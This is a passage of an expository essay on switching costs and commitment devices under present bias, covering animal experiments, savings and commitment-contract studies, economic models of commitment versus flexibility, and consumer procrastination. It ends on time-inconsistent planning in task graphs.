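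At the thirty-first peck, however, the bird faces the same choice it faced when one peck was enough, with the small reward worth 1.67 and the large one 1. So the added delay explains why a pigeon starts on the key for the larger reward, but not why it finishes there. The delay could also explain why it finishes there if the bird loses count, because every peck would then seem to come from the middle of the run, with food still some way off.

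In *Effects of pre-trial response requirements on self-control choices by rats and pigeons*, Mazur (2012) required animals to make either 1 or 40 responses before each trial began, and then let them choose between a small and a larger reward. The larger reward required more responses than the small one or, in the second half of each experiment, a longer wait. Mazur raised and lowered this requirement until an animal chose the two rewards about equally often, which measured how many responses or how long a wait it would accept for the larger reward.

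In some conditions, mainly those with waits, the rats tolerated a longer delay after 40 responses than after 1. The pigeons showed no consistent effect in any condition.

Mazur's animals faced the same kind of decision at the moment of choice however much work they had just done, so his results with pigeons don't support the idea that working or waiting makes a pigeon patient in general. What seems to have mattered in the 31-peck experiment is that the bird could do the work on the key that would later produce the reward. If so, delay and persistence are two parts of one explanation more than competing explanations, because the delay gets the bird to start on the right key and persistence keeps it there. But failing to find an effect in one procedure is fairly weak evidence about another.

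The rats' behavior needs a different explanation, and Mazur suggests two. One is that rats are more sensitive than pigeons to how much food they get in the long run. Suppose a rat can have one pellet after 2 seconds or three after 10. If a new trial starts immediately after each reward, the small reward brings in more food per second. If each trial begins with 20 seconds of work, the small reward brings one pellet every 22 seconds and the large one brings three every 30, so the large one brings in more food per second. Mazur's other suggestion is that rats discount delayed food less steeply than pigeons do.

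### Staying because one has stayed

De la Piedad, Field and Rachlin (2006), in *The influence of prior choices on current choice*, studied persistence on its own. Three pigeons could peck at a key that gave food at random times, with the same chance of food each second however long the bird had been there. At any point the bird could move to a second key, which started a fixed wait for food and closed the first key. Its prospects on both keys therefore stayed constant while it pecked at the first. Yet the longer it had been pecking there, the less likely it was to leave.

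The researchers suggested that this sort of persistence might serve as a commitment device, as sunk costs can. The charge for leaving never rose, so waiting did not create a switching cost.

A falling rate of switching can also come from sorting. If a pigeon is more inclined to switch on some trials than on others, it will leave early on those trials, and the long waits will mostly be trials on which it was never going to leave. In another experiment, the researchers opened the second key only for a brief window, and the birds switched at a high rate whether the window came early or late. So waiting alone didn't stop them from switching. Having passed up earlier chances to leave seems to be what matters, which fits both the sorting explanation and the idea that each decision to stay strengthens the next.

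Persistence can also hold an animal to the wrong thing. Gomes-Ng and colleagues compared three tasks with six pigeons. In the ordinary one, a bird chose between two helpings of grain after 5, 30 or 55 seconds and four helpings after 60. It preferred the two. The other tasks imitated an animal feeding at a patch:

- In the first, the bird received two helpings after the shorter delay and could then stay for two more, which arrived at the 60-second mark, or leave.
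- In the second, it began with four helpings and could then stay for two more or leave. If it left, the next four arrived after 60 seconds.

The pigeons tended to stay in both tasks, which got them the larger reward in the first and the smaller one in the second. They kept staying even when staying took more effort than leaving, which amounts to a negative switching cost. They also stayed when both rewards took equally long to arrive.

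Gomes-Ng and colleagues suggest that pigeons tend to repeat whatever was just rewarded. A peck to stay also turned on a light that signalled food, whereas a peck to leave turned on one that had never been paired with food. Pigeons may be unusually inclined to stay. Blue jays in an earlier experiment chose the larger reward much more often in the second task than in the ordinary one, and Gomes-Ng and colleagues note that jays store food in many places and may be readier to move on. An experiment on switching costs therefore needs a comparison group with no cost. Otherwise, researchers will credit the cost with some staying that would have happened anyway.

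### People offered a restriction or a penalty

People, like the pigeons tested in 1972, do better when they can remove the temptation. In the first experiment of *Restricting Temptations*, a study of precommitment and the brain, 58 participants got the larger, later reward more often when they could rule out the smaller one in advance than when they had to rely on willpower or made a plain choice between the two rewards. In a second experiment with 20 people, precommitment again worked better than willpower, but its advantage over the plain choice was not statistically significant. The most impulsive people gained the most from precommitment. This is partly to be expected, because the study measured impulsiveness by how often a person's willpower failed, and people whose willpower rarely failed had little room to improve.

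Zhang and Greiner tested the demand for precommitment with 87 people at the University of New South Wales, using gift cards as rewards. They first asked how long each person would wait for a larger card instead of a smaller one, starting from a near date and then from a later date. For example, someone might wait up to three weeks for the larger card from the near date and up to eight from the later one. If the larger card takes five extra weeks, she will prefer it while the choice is far off but take the smaller one when the time comes. About a third of the participants were present-biased in this way. Roughly another third had the opposite bias and became more patient as the choice approached.

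Zhang and Greiner then offered each person ways to restrict her later choices, based on her answers. The table gives the range of acceptance among people with either bias, across two reward sizes.

| Offer | Share who accepted |
|---|---|
| Remove the tempting option, free of charge | 16–31% |
| Remove it for $2 | 3–7% |
| Remove it and wait three days longer | 8–19% |
| Remove it and wait three days less | 44–55% |
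| Keep it, with a penalty of $2, $6 or an extra week's wait | 0–7% |
| Keep it, with an extra week's wait, and get the other card three days sooner | 32–52% |

Hardly anyone wanted a penalty. As in the pigeon experiment with the blackout, the penalty was a fine on one option rather than a switching cost. The refusals don't prove that people were naive, because a $2 penalty may be far too small to change a choice between a $100 card and a $130 one, and a person who knew this would be right to turn it down.

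The free restriction is a better test, because anyone who foresaw her own reversal should have accepted it, and more than two thirds did not. But the offer to remove the tempting option *and* shorten the wait by three days raises doubts about this test too, because only about half took it, when in theory everyone should, naive or sophisticated. Some people probably wanted to keep their options open. Others may not have had the bias that their answers suggested, since the researchers inferred it from two questions at a time. The stakes were also low for most of them, because only six of the 87 were paid for these choices.

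Answers about hypothetical cases were very different. When Zhang and Greiner described such cases, 91 per cent of people said they would accept a bet with a friend to quit smoking, and 52 per cent said they would accept a savings product that restricted them.

### Withdrawal penalties assigned at random

A penalty for early withdrawal is a true switching cost, because the saver pays it whatever she wants the money for. American retirement accounts generally carry a 10 per cent penalty on withdrawals before age 59½, but savers still withdraw a good deal of money early. Beshears and colleagues cite an estimate that for every dollar households under 55 paid into such accounts in 2010, they withdrew 20 cents with a penalty and another 21 cents under exemptions.

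To find out how savers respond to different penalties, the researchers ran two online experiments with 1,045 American adults. In the first, 495 people decided how they would split $50, $100 or $500 between two accounts, and a lottery then determined which sum each received. Savers could withdraw money from the "Freedom Account" at almost any time, while money in the "Goal Account" was tied up until a date they chose, at most a year away.

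When both accounts paid 22 per cent interest a year, people put 39 per cent of the money into the Goal Account if the penalty was 10 per cent, 45 per cent if it was 20 per cent, and 56 per cent if they couldn't withdraw at all. The difference between the first two figures could be due to chance, but people put in significantly more under the ban than under either penalty.

The increase in deposits as the Goal Account became stricter is more informative than the amount deposited in any one version. People may put money in an account with an encouraging name just because they think the researchers want them to. But each participant saw only one version, so a wish to please doesn't readily explain the increase. The result fits sophisticated savers, but it would also fit people with stable preferences who dislike being tempted, as in Gul and Pesendorfer's model.

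The pattern disappeared when the Goal Account paid a higher interest rate of 23 per cent. It then attracted about 60 per cent of the money whatever the penalty. Beshears and colleagues think the higher return drew in people who saw no need to bind themselves, and that these people's dislike of stiff penalties offset the sophisticated savers' preference for them. With a 10 per cent penalty, the extra percentage point of interest raised the account's share of the money from 39 to 58 per cent, about as much as a complete ban on early withdrawals did.

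These results all concern the first choice. It is harder to tell from the first experiment whether the penalties then kept anyone from withdrawing, because people with different penalties had also deposited different amounts and picked different dates. Withdrawals hardly differed between the groups, and in every group at least 63 per cent of the money stayed in the accounts until the end, even though people could have withdrawn much of it freely.

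The second experiment dealt with this problem. Its 550 participants each divided $100, then a computer gave about half of them the split they had chosen and put all of the others' money in the Freedom Account. The two groups had wanted the same things on average, so any difference in withdrawals came from the restrictions. Across all versions, people who got their Goal Accounts withdrew significantly less. The accounts with a 10 per cent penalty contributed to this reduction, which is the most direct evidence here that a moderate switching cost can keep people to an earlier decision. However, the researchers could not see the participants' other accounts, and some people may have left this money alone while spending more from elsewhere.

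When both kinds of Goal Account were available, people put 34 per cent of their money in the one that banned early withdrawals and 16 per cent in the one that charged a 10 per cent penalty for them.

Another version allowed early withdrawals only in a financial emergency, but the saver had only to type a sentence declaring one. This account attracted 45 per cent of the money, compared with 54 per cent for the account that banned early withdrawals, and it did little to reduce withdrawals. It resembles the promise to a brother who will release the saver if her roof leaks but has only her word that it does. The only deterrent to a false claim was the discomfort of lying, which seems to have been too weak.

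Beshears and colleagues warn against applying their figures directly to retirement saving. The money was a windfall, the sums were small, and the interest rates were far above anything a bank would pay.

### Savers who set their own penalty

In John's Philippine experiment, clients chose the size of their own penalty for defaulting. They agreed to make regular deposits for three to six months, saving for expenses such as school fees or house repairs. When a client defaulted, the bank gave her penalty to charity. The penalty applied whatever her reason for leaving the plan, except in a few emergencies such as a natural disaster. It was therefore a switching cost, but a demanding one, because a client who did nothing would end up paying it.

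The bank could enforce the penalty because every client had to deposit at least the minimum penalty when she opened the account. No friend could excuse her from paying, and the bank gained nothing by collecting it.

On average the offer added 429 pesos to savings that would otherwise have grown by 27, but more than half of the clients defaulted. Of the 63 who defaulted, 31 lost everything they had paid in, and 35 never made a payment after the opening deposit.

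John also offered some people an account that locked their savings until they reached a chosen date or amount but did not require regular payments. 42 per cent took it, against 27 per cent for the account that required them, but the offer raised savings by only 148 pesos. Of the clients who opened one, 79 per cent made no deposits after the first, a problem that a lock on withdrawals does not address.

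John explains the defaults mainly by partial self-knowledge: many clients knew they needed a penalty but underestimated how large it had to be. Bad luck can't account for most of the defaults. In surveys, about 3 per cent of people a week had an emergency such as illness or a lost job, whereas 31 per cent of clients dropped out straight after opening their accounts. Even the unluckiest person in the sample had only about one emergency every five weeks, so accident-prone clients dropping out first can't explain the difference either.

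Other explanations fit parts of the evidence:

- A tropical storm hit the region in December, but by then 41 of the 63 defaults had already happened.
- People tended to expect higher incomes than they got. Those who defaulted, however, were no more wrong than those who finished.
- Clients who lived far from the bank were no more likely to default.
- Clients with little say over their household's money defaulted more often. Some may have found out only after signing up how hard it was to set money aside every week.

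Present-biased people who were aware of their bias defaulted less, which is suggestive but thin direct evidence for partial self-knowledge. John measured awareness by asking people how they would ideally spread ten restaurant vouchers over two years and how they would be tempted to spread them. She identified present bias from choices between money sooner and money later. This test classed only 22 per cent of the defaulters as present-biased, compared with 17 per cent of the whole sample. She thinks it missed many cases, because over a third of the people always chose the earlier money, so their choices didn't show whether their patience changed with time.

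Some clients did learn from the experience. When the bank invited clients to sign up for a second round, about two thirds of those who had finished their plans accepted, but 71 per cent of those who had defaulted declined.

People who underestimate their present bias can set themselves far too small a penalty. Zhang and Greiner cite three studies of work and gym attendance in which people predicted, on average, a third or less of their own present bias. Suppose a workout takes an effort of 9.5 and brings a later benefit of 10, and a woman's beta is 0.7. When the time comes, she values the benefit at 7, so she needs an immediate penalty of 2.5 for staying at home. If she foresees only a third of her bias, she expects a beta of 0.9 and thinks a penalty of 0.5 will do, which is a fifth of what she needs.

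### What signing up reveals

John also collected results from other studies of commitment. The studies in this table offered no reward for joining, so people with stable preferences would have had little reason to do so.

| Offer | Accepted | Kept to it |
|---|---|---|
| Savings locked until a goal | 28% | 10% of those with a target amount reached it within a year |
| Smokers lose their savings if they fail a nicotine test | 11% | 34% |
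| Gym users lose a stake after 14 days without a visit | 12% | 63% |
| Patients with high blood pressure pay in advance for check-ups | 14% | 34% attended at least one |
| Drinkers receive a payment only if they pass an alcohol test | 49%, or 32% if this meant giving up money | 63% |
| Data-entry workers lose half a day's pay below a target | 36% | 97% |

Most people turned down most of these offers, and in half of the cases most of those who accepted didn't follow through. The data-entry workers are the exception. John points out that their employer set large stakes, while the workers set themselves modest targets. That is nearly the reverse of her own experiment, in which clients chose small stakes. People who miss a target may still benefit from trying, as when a smoker fails the test but has smoked less.

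In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera and colleagues (2022) give good reason not to read the second column as a measure of how many people know they have a problem with self-control. They offered 1,248 gym users contracts that penalised them for going too seldom, and many accepted and exercised more as a result. They also offered contracts that penalised going too often. About half of those who took the first kind also took the second, though hardly anyone can need both. Some people may accept whatever contract they are offered, or have only a rough idea of what it is worth to them.

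Carrera and colleagues found little connection between signing up and either present bias or people's awareness of it. Information that made people more aware of their bias reduced demand for contracts. In John's experiment, too, present-biased people who reported strong temptation were less likely to sign up. Zhang and Greiner describe that result as unpredicted, but John's model does predict it for people who know they can't save without help. If these people expect strong temptation, they also expect to need a penalty too large to risk. Someone who underestimates her temptation thinks a small penalty will be enough, so she thinks the contract puts little money at risk.

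The refusals are just as hard to interpret, since on Laibson's account even people who foresee their own behaviour may refuse, to stay flexible or to avoid a fee. Suppose a lock on a savings account would save a woman 3 in a month when she would otherwise give in to temptation, but cost her 10 in a month when she needs the money for an emergency. If every month is one or the other, she should refuse the lock when the chance of an emergency is above 3 in 13, or about 23 per cent. If the bank charges 1 for the lock, the cutoff falls to about 15 per cent.

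Flexibility probably doesn't explain everything, because in the experiments by Beshears and colleagues people put more money into accounts that banned early withdrawals than into accounts that charged a 10 per cent penalty for them. But they had just received that money unexpectedly and could easily do without it for a few months. A household that might need its savings for a hospital bill has a stronger reason to refuse a ban.

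## When the cost holds the agent to the wrong course

A switching cost is the same whatever the reason for changing course. In the example of the student who booked a maths tutor, only a preference shift could make her want to switch. On Saturday she preferred the boat trip by 5, though by her Monday values she lost 4 by going. Now suppose her preferences shift this way with probability $p$. Otherwise they stay the same, but she learns on Friday night that the tutor can't explain anything. The tutoring is then worth only 2 to her and the boat trip still 6, so she would gain 4 by switching, by both her Monday and her Saturday values.

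| Cost of changing | If she is tempted | If the tutor is bad |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | goes on the boat, gets 6 | goes on the boat, gets 6 |
| 5 | stays, gets 10 | stays, gets 2 |

With the cost, she can expect $10p+2(1-p)$ by her Monday values. This exceeds 6 only if $p$ is above one half, so she should impose the cost only if she is more likely to be tempted than to have a good reason to switch.

More generally, let $L$ be what the earlier self loses if the later self gives in to temptation, and $G$ what both selves gain from a justified change. The cost $c$ is large enough to stop the temptation. If $G$ is no larger than $c$, she stays when she shouldn't and misses $G$. If $G$ is larger, she changes and pays $c$. The cost therefore hurts her by whichever is smaller, and she gains from imposing it if

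$$p\,L > (1-p)\,\min(G,c).$$

If the tutoring turns out to be worth nothing, $G$ is 6. She cancels, pays 5 and ends up with 1, so $p$ has to be above five ninths. The cutoff would be the same if the tutor were so bad that $G$ was 16, because she could still cancel for 5. If she could not cancel, she would lose the full 16, and $p$ would have to be above 80 per cent.

This is a reason not to set the cost much higher than the temptation requires. The extra cost protects her if she has underestimated the temptation, but it also makes justified changes harder or prevents them.

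An agent still switches when the gain is large enough to exceed the switching cost, so the cost would work well if good reasons were always stronger than temptations. Present bias makes this less likely, because the reward from a temptation usually comes at once and the reward from a better plan usually comes later. This is why any cost that kept the saver from going on holiday also kept her in a bad fund.

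### A minimum instead of a charge

Economists have studied this trade-off mostly in the case of saving. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, consider a person who divides a fixed sum between spending now, $c$, and savings for later, $k$. Before she decides, she learns how urgent her current needs are. A number $\theta$ measures the urgency, and she then maximizes

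$$\theta\,U(c)+\beta\,W(k),$$

where $U$ and $W$ are her satisfaction from spending now and later. Her earlier self wants the same thing without the beta. The two selves agree about how much a leaking roof matters and disagree only about how much the future matters. Nobody else can observe $\theta$, she has no insurance against a high $\theta$, and any money she gives up as a penalty is lost.

Amador and colleagues ask which combinations of spending and saving the earlier self should leave available. For a wide range of assumptions about $\theta$, she should set a minimum level of savings, with no exceptions, and let the later self spend freely as long as savings stay at or above it. In terms of switching costs, the best charge is zero down to the minimum and prohibitive below it.

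The reasoning starts from the fact that a biased person with need $\theta$ makes the same choice as an unbiased person with need $\theta/\beta$. With a beta of 0.8, someone whose need is 1 spends as if it were 1.25. If needs of 1.25 do occur, her spending looks justified. But if needs never go above 1.5, someone whose need is 1.4 will want to spend as if it were 1.75, which no real need could justify. The earlier self loses nothing by ruling that out. In fact the minimum should begin to bind somewhat earlier, at the need $\theta_p$ for which

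$$\frac{\theta_p}{\beta} = E[\theta \mid \theta \ge \theta_p].$$

The right-hand side is the average need among the cases in which the minimum binds, so the minimum is right for the average case. Among these cases, it is too strict for the most urgent needs and too lax for the least urgent.

For example, suppose that any need between 0.5 and 1.5 is equally likely, and that satisfaction in each period rises with the logarithm of spending. The formula then gives these results:

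| Beta | When the minimum binds | Minimum share saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | never | 40% |
| 0.8 | half the time | 44% |
| 0.65 | 78% of the time | 47% |
| 0.5 | always | 50% |

As the temptation grows stronger, the minimum rises and she keeps less freedom. When beta is one half, her best choice is to fix her savings in advance and ignore what she later learns about her needs.

She can create such a minimum herself by putting part of her money in a locked account and the rest in an ordinary one at the same interest rate. Amador and colleagues extend the result to more periods, provided her needs in one period don't predict her needs in the next. When her needs do predict later ones, the best rule depends on what happened earlier, as Halac and Yared found in a similar model of governments that overspend.

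A minimum alone is enough only if larger needs don't become rarer too quickly. With a beta of 0.8, a need that is 1 per cent larger can be at most about 6 per cent less likely, and with a beta of 0.5 at most about 3 per cent. If the likelihood falls faster, the earlier self can do better by also banning a middle range of spending. People who would have chosen amounts in that range must then spend either less or more. When larger needs are much rarer, most of these people will be near the lower end of the banned range and will spend less.

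### Penalties that destroy money

Banks and retirement plans often charge for early withdrawals instead of forbidding them, and people do pay these charges. Ambrus and Egorov, in *Commitment-Flexibility Trade-Off and Withdrawal Penalties*, show that such a penalty can be part of the best contract even though the earlier self sees the money as wasted. This can be true even when there are only two possible levels of need, a case in which Amador and colleagues, using the same model, had concluded that she never needs to waste money.

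For example, a saver with a beta of 0.6 has 100 in an account, worth 100 to her if she leaves it there. Spending it now would be worth 80 in ordinary times and 300 in an emergency. Without any restriction she always spends it, because she counts the savings as only 60. A penalty of 25 per cent lowers the 80 to 60, which is just enough to stop her in ordinary times, but she still withdraws the money in an emergency.

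| Arrangement | Ordinary times | Emergency |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 80 | 300 |
| Penalty of 25 per cent | 100 | 225 |
| Complete ban | 100 | 100 |

In this example, the penalty is always better for her than the ban. Compared with having no restriction, the penalty gains her 20 in ordinary times and loses her 75 in an emergency, so it is better if the chance of an emergency is below 21 per cent. If spending in an emergency were worth only 120, the penalty would leave her with 90 and she would prefer the ban. A wasteful penalty therefore suits someone whose emergencies are rare but serious.

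Ambrus and Egorov trace the disagreement to the earlier analysis's assumption that the saver always keeps something for later. If she does, the contract can deter false claims of an emergency in a less wasteful way than a penalty. It can require anyone who claims an emergency to take out a little too much now and keep too little for later, which bothers a saver in ordinary times more than one in an emergency. But a saver who needs all her money now has no remaining savings to give up, so the contract has to destroy some of the money instead.

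### Penalties that come back

A penalty is less harmful if somebody gets the money. Suppose many savers like the one above pool their penalties and add an equal share to everyone's savings. A saver in an emergency still loses 25 that would have been worth 75 to her, but the others gain 25 in total. The net loss is 50, and the penalty is now worth having if the chance of an emergency is below 29 per cent.

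In *Optimal Illiquidity*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2023) study a government that can return penalties in this way. It makes people put money into one or more accounts, each with its own penalty for withdrawals before retirement, and redistributes the penalties it collects. People have different needs, which the government can't observe. They are naive, so nobody would choose to lock up money. The government judges the results without present bias.

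If everyone has the same beta, a single account with a penalty of about $1-\beta$ comes very close to the best possible result. With a beta of 0.6, the penalty is 40 per cent, so a dollar withdrawn buys 60 cents' worth of spending, while the bias makes a dollar left in the account count as 60 cents. Because both values fall by the same proportion, people withdraw money exactly when they would have done so without the bias. The 25 per cent penalty was enough for the saver above only because she faced a single, known temptation. If spending had been worth 95 to her, a 25 per cent penalty would not have stopped her, but a 40 per cent penalty would have.

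But people's betas probably differ, and if they do, no single penalty suits everyone. With a 40 per cent penalty, someone with a beta of 0.9 leaves 100 in the account unless spending it is worth more than 150 to her. If the penalty is 10 per cent, someone with a beta of 0.6 withdraws the 100 whenever spending it is worth more than about 67 to her, and she also pays the penalty.

Beshears and colleagues find that two accounts together then do nearly as well as the best possible scheme. One has no penalty for early withdrawal, and the other is closed until retirement and holds enough to keep people's spending almost steady when they stop working. The closed account helps the most impatient people a great deal and harms the patient ones little, because they would have saved much of the money anyway.

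A third account with a penalty of around 13 per cent improves matters slightly. Many people withdraw from it early, and the most impatient pay most of the penalties. Because everyone shares the money from these penalties, the patient gain almost as much from this account as the impatient lose.

The two-account scheme resembles the minimum-savings rule of Amador and colleagues but is justified differently. They ruled out returning the money, whereas Beshears and colleagues return it and still want a closed account because people have different betas. A person who sets a switching cost for herself without knowing her own beta also has to allow for a range of values.

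### Always about to leave

So far the switching cost has kept people from changes they would otherwise have made, for good reasons or bad. Naive people can also stay on a course that none of their selves has ever preferred. The woman in the pottery class kept putting off the change because she always expected to make it the next day. The same happens with household contracts, but there the firm can set its price accordingly.

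A woman needs an internet connection for two years, and her provider charges $5 a month more than a rival with the same service. Switching takes an evening's work that she would pay $20 to avoid. Her beta is one half, so she gives anything in the future half the weight it would have now. Switching now would save her $120 over the two years, which she counts as $60, so it seems worth the effort. But if she waits a month, she counts the extra $5 and the later effort as only $12.50, less than the $20 of effort now. She therefore puts off switching, and a month later she does the same.

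After sixteen months, she values the remaining $40 of savings at $20, so switching no longer seems worth the trouble. She ends up paying $120 to avoid a $20 task, although for most of that time she meant to do it.

*Procrastination Markets* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka, 2024), which presents an earlier version of the model by Andre and colleagues, distinguishes these two reasons for staying. Either the consumer thinks switching isn't worth the effort, or she thinks switching next time is better than switching now. If the woman had only one chance to switch, at the start, the provider could overcharge her by at most $40 in total without losing her. With a chance every month, it can overcharge her by $20 a month, or $480 in total. If she could switch every two weeks, the limit would be about $40 a month. Heidhues and colleagues call this a "competition paradox" because more offers from rivals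 can let her own provider charge more.

The amounts can be much larger with realistic figures. Using an estimated beta of 0.53 and one chance to switch a year, Andre and colleagues calculate that a consumer would pass up a gain she values at $950 at that moment to avoid an effort worth $20. Even with a beta of 0.9, she would pass up $218. This may explain why economists who assume stable preferences sometimes estimate implausible switching costs, such as $1,716 for refinancing a mortgage.

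Andre and colleagues also surveyed 3,449 American consumers in May 2025 about their internet, mobile and streaming contracts, and contacted them again two months later. People had switched or cancelled only 39 per cent of the contracts they had planned to leave in that time, and only 18 per cent for home internet. Effort alone explains this poorly, because the median person valued avoiding the work of changing internet provider at just $20.

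The consumers were also asked about a service that would switch them immediately, for the fee they had named plus a fifth of the first two months' extra savings. They accepted it for 23 per cent of the contracts they planned to leave, and then left only 44 per cent of the rest of those contracts by themselves. Most of those who refused said the service was too expensive or switching was easy enough to do alone. However, the offer was hypothetical, and some people may have distrusted such a service for reasons unrelated to procrastination.

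### What firms do with the cost

In *Contract Design and Self-Control* (2004), Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier showed that a firm maximizes its profit from naive customers by introducing switching costs and charging low fees at first and high ones later. A customer who expects to leave when the fee rises judges the contract by its first few months. If she then stays, the firm earns the high fee for much longer than she expected. A sophisticated customer would know that she was going to stay and would consider the later fee before signing.

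In models of this kind, customers often get some of the money back. A customer is valuable to a firm once she has signed, so firms compete for her with generous opening offers, which can reduce their profits to zero. Andre and colleagues find that procrastination can weaken this competition too. Suppose two internet providers each offer new customers some free months, and a naive customer plans to use up one offer and then the other. If one firm adds a free month, she sees it partly as delaying the effort of switching by a month, so it attracts her less than an equal price cut should. If one firm lowers its regular price instead, she hardly cares, because she doesn't expect to pay that price for long, so neither firm gains much by improving its offer.

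In their survey, customers chose between two hypothetical providers, one of which was a third more expensive but free for the first three months. The expensive one was chosen by 52 per cent when they could cancel at any time, but by only 12 per cent when the contract bound them for two years. The freedom to leave made the worse long-term contract more attractive. That contract was the right choice for people who really would leave after three months, but the pattern was the same among those who had just failed to carry out a planned switch.

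This is why making it easier to switch doesn't always help. If switching is so troublesome that the woman expects never to do it, she compares long-run prices before she signs, and firms have to compete on them. If switching is easier, she may expect to do it soon and so pay less attention to the regular price, but she may still not switch.

### When to make leaving easier

Murooka and Schwarz (2016), in *The Timing of Choice-Enhancing Policies*, show that the effect of making it easier to leave a service depends on when leaving becomes easier. In their model, a firm automatically enrols people in a service with a free trial and charges them when the trial ends. People can leave at enrolment or during the trial, and both take some effort. Some people are naive and present-biased, and the rest have stable preferences.

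Suppose leaving takes an effort of 10, and 40 per cent of customers are naive with a beta of one half. The firm can charge everyone 10, or charge 20 and keep only the naive customers, who count a later payment of 20 as 10. It charges 10, because the lower price earns 10 per customer enrolled and the higher price earns 8. A regulator then reduces the effort of leaving from 10 to 6 at one of the two moments.

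| Where leaving becomes easier | Price the firm charges | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 10 | everyone stays and pays 10 |
| At enrolment | 20 | naive customers stay and pay 20, the others leave at an effort of 6 |
| During the trial, just before the charge | 6 | everyone stays and pays 6 |

Easier cancellation at enrolment raises people's average loss from 10 to 11.6. Customers with stable preferences would now leave at once if the price were above 6, so the firm would earn only 6 by keeping everyone. Naive customers don't leave at once, because an effort of 6 today seems worse to them than half of an effort of 10 later. The firm therefore lets the others leave and charges the naive customers 20.

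Just before the charge, nobody can plan to leave later. Both groups respond to the easier cancellation procedure, and the firm has to lower its price. Murooka and Schwarz therefore recommend requiring firms to offer a simple way to cancel whenever the price rises, even if they announced the increase in advance.

When there are many payments, making it easier to leave before the first one isn't enough. The firm could keep the first payment small, so that naive customers put off leaving, and then raise the price. It may even keep cancellation easy from then on, because people who think they can easily leave next month are more likely to stay this month.

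### Costs that expire, cooling-off periods and exemptions

A switching cost that expires on a fixed date, like the withdrawal penalty on the Goal Account that Beshears and colleagues tested, limits the harm when the first choice turns out to be bad. Suppose a saver finds a fund that would earn her 1 more a week than her present fund, which costs 5 to leave. If the cost expires in three weeks, she can wait and forgo 3 instead of paying 5.

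But someone whose preferences have changed permanently can also wait for the penalty to expire. The police recruit who planned to leave after two years would stay on once the penalty for staying had lapsed. A saver who is still prone to temptation can reach all her money on the day the account unlocks. An expiry date works best when the plan ends on the same day, for instance when the saver pays the deposit on her flat that day.

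Another option is to let the contract expire instead of the switching cost. If the internet contract ended automatically, the woman could no longer stay with it just by doing nothing. Murooka and Schwarz point out that people who want to continue would then have to sign up again, and that a present-biased person may put that off too.

A deadline on the right to leave can also help, because it takes away the option of switching next month. If the woman had only today to leave her provider, she would compare an effort of 20 with savings that she counts as 60, and she would switch. However, a deadline is harmful if she forgets it or if her reason for leaving appears only afterwards. A firm may also be able to get round the deadline by altering the product slightly, which gives customers a new right to cancel and so a new chance to procrastinate.

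A cooling-off period lets people cancel for free shortly after they sign. It helps those who signed on impulse, since the mood may pass within a few days. It harms those who planned carefully and expect to be tempted, because they have no commitment until the period ends. Most new information also arrives too late for the period to help. The student, for example, may not hear that her tutor is bad until after it has ended.

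A cooling-off period also makes leaving easier at enrolment, which was the harmful case in Murooka and Schwarz's model. If cancelling takes no effort, even naive customers cancel at once and the problem disappears. In the example above, any effort below 5 is small enough, but finding a form or returning a parcel may take too much.

An exemption waives the switching cost if the agent can show that a particular event has happened. Amador and colleagues note that if others could verify a person's needs, a contract could depend on those needs, and commitment would not conflict with flexibility. Some retirement systems partly do this. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2015) reported that employers' retirement accounts in Canada and Australia allowed early withdrawals only for the long-term unemployed.

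Checking claims is expensive, however. The saver who paid a 25 per cent penalty in an emergency lost 75, so she would do better with a ban that exempts emergencies as long as proving one cost her less than that. Halac and Yared find in *Commitment vs Flexibility with Costly Verification* that if checks are cheap enough, the best rule is a limit with an escape clause. The agent chooses freely up to the limit, and beyond it she can ask for a check and then take whatever action her situation justifies. If checks are more expensive, it may be better to require them only for middling requests and let some larger ones through unchecked. Presumably a person with a modest need has little to gain from an extreme request, so fewer people would make one dishonestly.

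Exemptions also cover only events that someone anticipated and that an outsider can confirm. A bank can ask for a roofer's bill or a letter from an employer. It would be much harder for the student to prove that her tutor explains things badly, or for someone two years into a career to prove that she has learned it doesn't suit her, because a person who is merely tempted could say the same.

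## Placing and sizing the cost in long tasks

In a task with many steps, someone has to decide which departures from the plan to penalize and by how much. Computer scientists took up this problem after *Time-Inconsistent Planning* (Kleinberg and Oren, 2014) described a task as a graph. Each node is a state of the work, and each edge is a step that takes some effort and leads to another state. The agent has to get from the start to the goal. At every node she looks for the path to the goal that takes the least effort, but she multiplies all effort after the next step by beta. She is naive, and she plans again after each step.

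At node $v$ she chooses the next node $w$ that makes

$$c(v,w)+\beta\,d(w)$$

as small as possible, where $c(v,w)$ is the effort of the step and $d(w)$ is the effort of the cheapest route from $w$ to the goal. If a reward $r$ awaits her there, she counts it as $\beta r$ all the way along, and she quits if even the best route looks more expensive than that.

### A fee on one edge

*Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan, 2016) uses a four-node graph that fits the case of a woman with a beta of one half who has a report to write.

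| Step | Hours of effort |
|---|---|
| From the start to finished notes | 3 |
| From finished notes to the finished report, by writing it tonight | 3 |
| From finished notes to tomorrow morning, by going to bed | 0 |
| From tomorrow morning to the finished report, with half the reading forgotten | 5 |

At the start, writing tonight counts as 3 hours plus half of 3, or 4.5, and writing tomorrow counts as 3 plus half of 5, or 5.5, so she plans to write tonight. Once she has her notes, writing now counts as 3 hours and writing tomorrow as 2.5, so she goes to bed. She ends up working 8 hours instead of 6.

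The two options become equal if she owes a fee worth half an hour of effort for going to bed before the report is finished. Under the usual assumption that an indifferent agent keeps to her plan, she writes the report that night and never pays the fee. The fee has to be on the right edge. A fee for taking notes would change nothing, and a fee for writing tomorrow would have to be twice as large, like the tutor's delayed bill.

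Postponement can add far more work than this. Suppose a job takes one hour today and 1.9 times as long with each day of delay. Tomorrow's 1.9 hours count as 0.95 today, so she waits, and she makes the same choice every day. After ten days the job takes 613 hours. Kleinberg and Oren prove that a naive agent's total effort can exceed the minimum by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of nodes. They also prove that any graph in which this happens contains a large structure like this one, with many chances to put off the same final step. That suggests charging for delay early. A fee worth 0.05 hours of work on the first day's delay would get the job done at once, but after nine days of delay the fee would have to be worth about 16 hours.

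### Fees and bans

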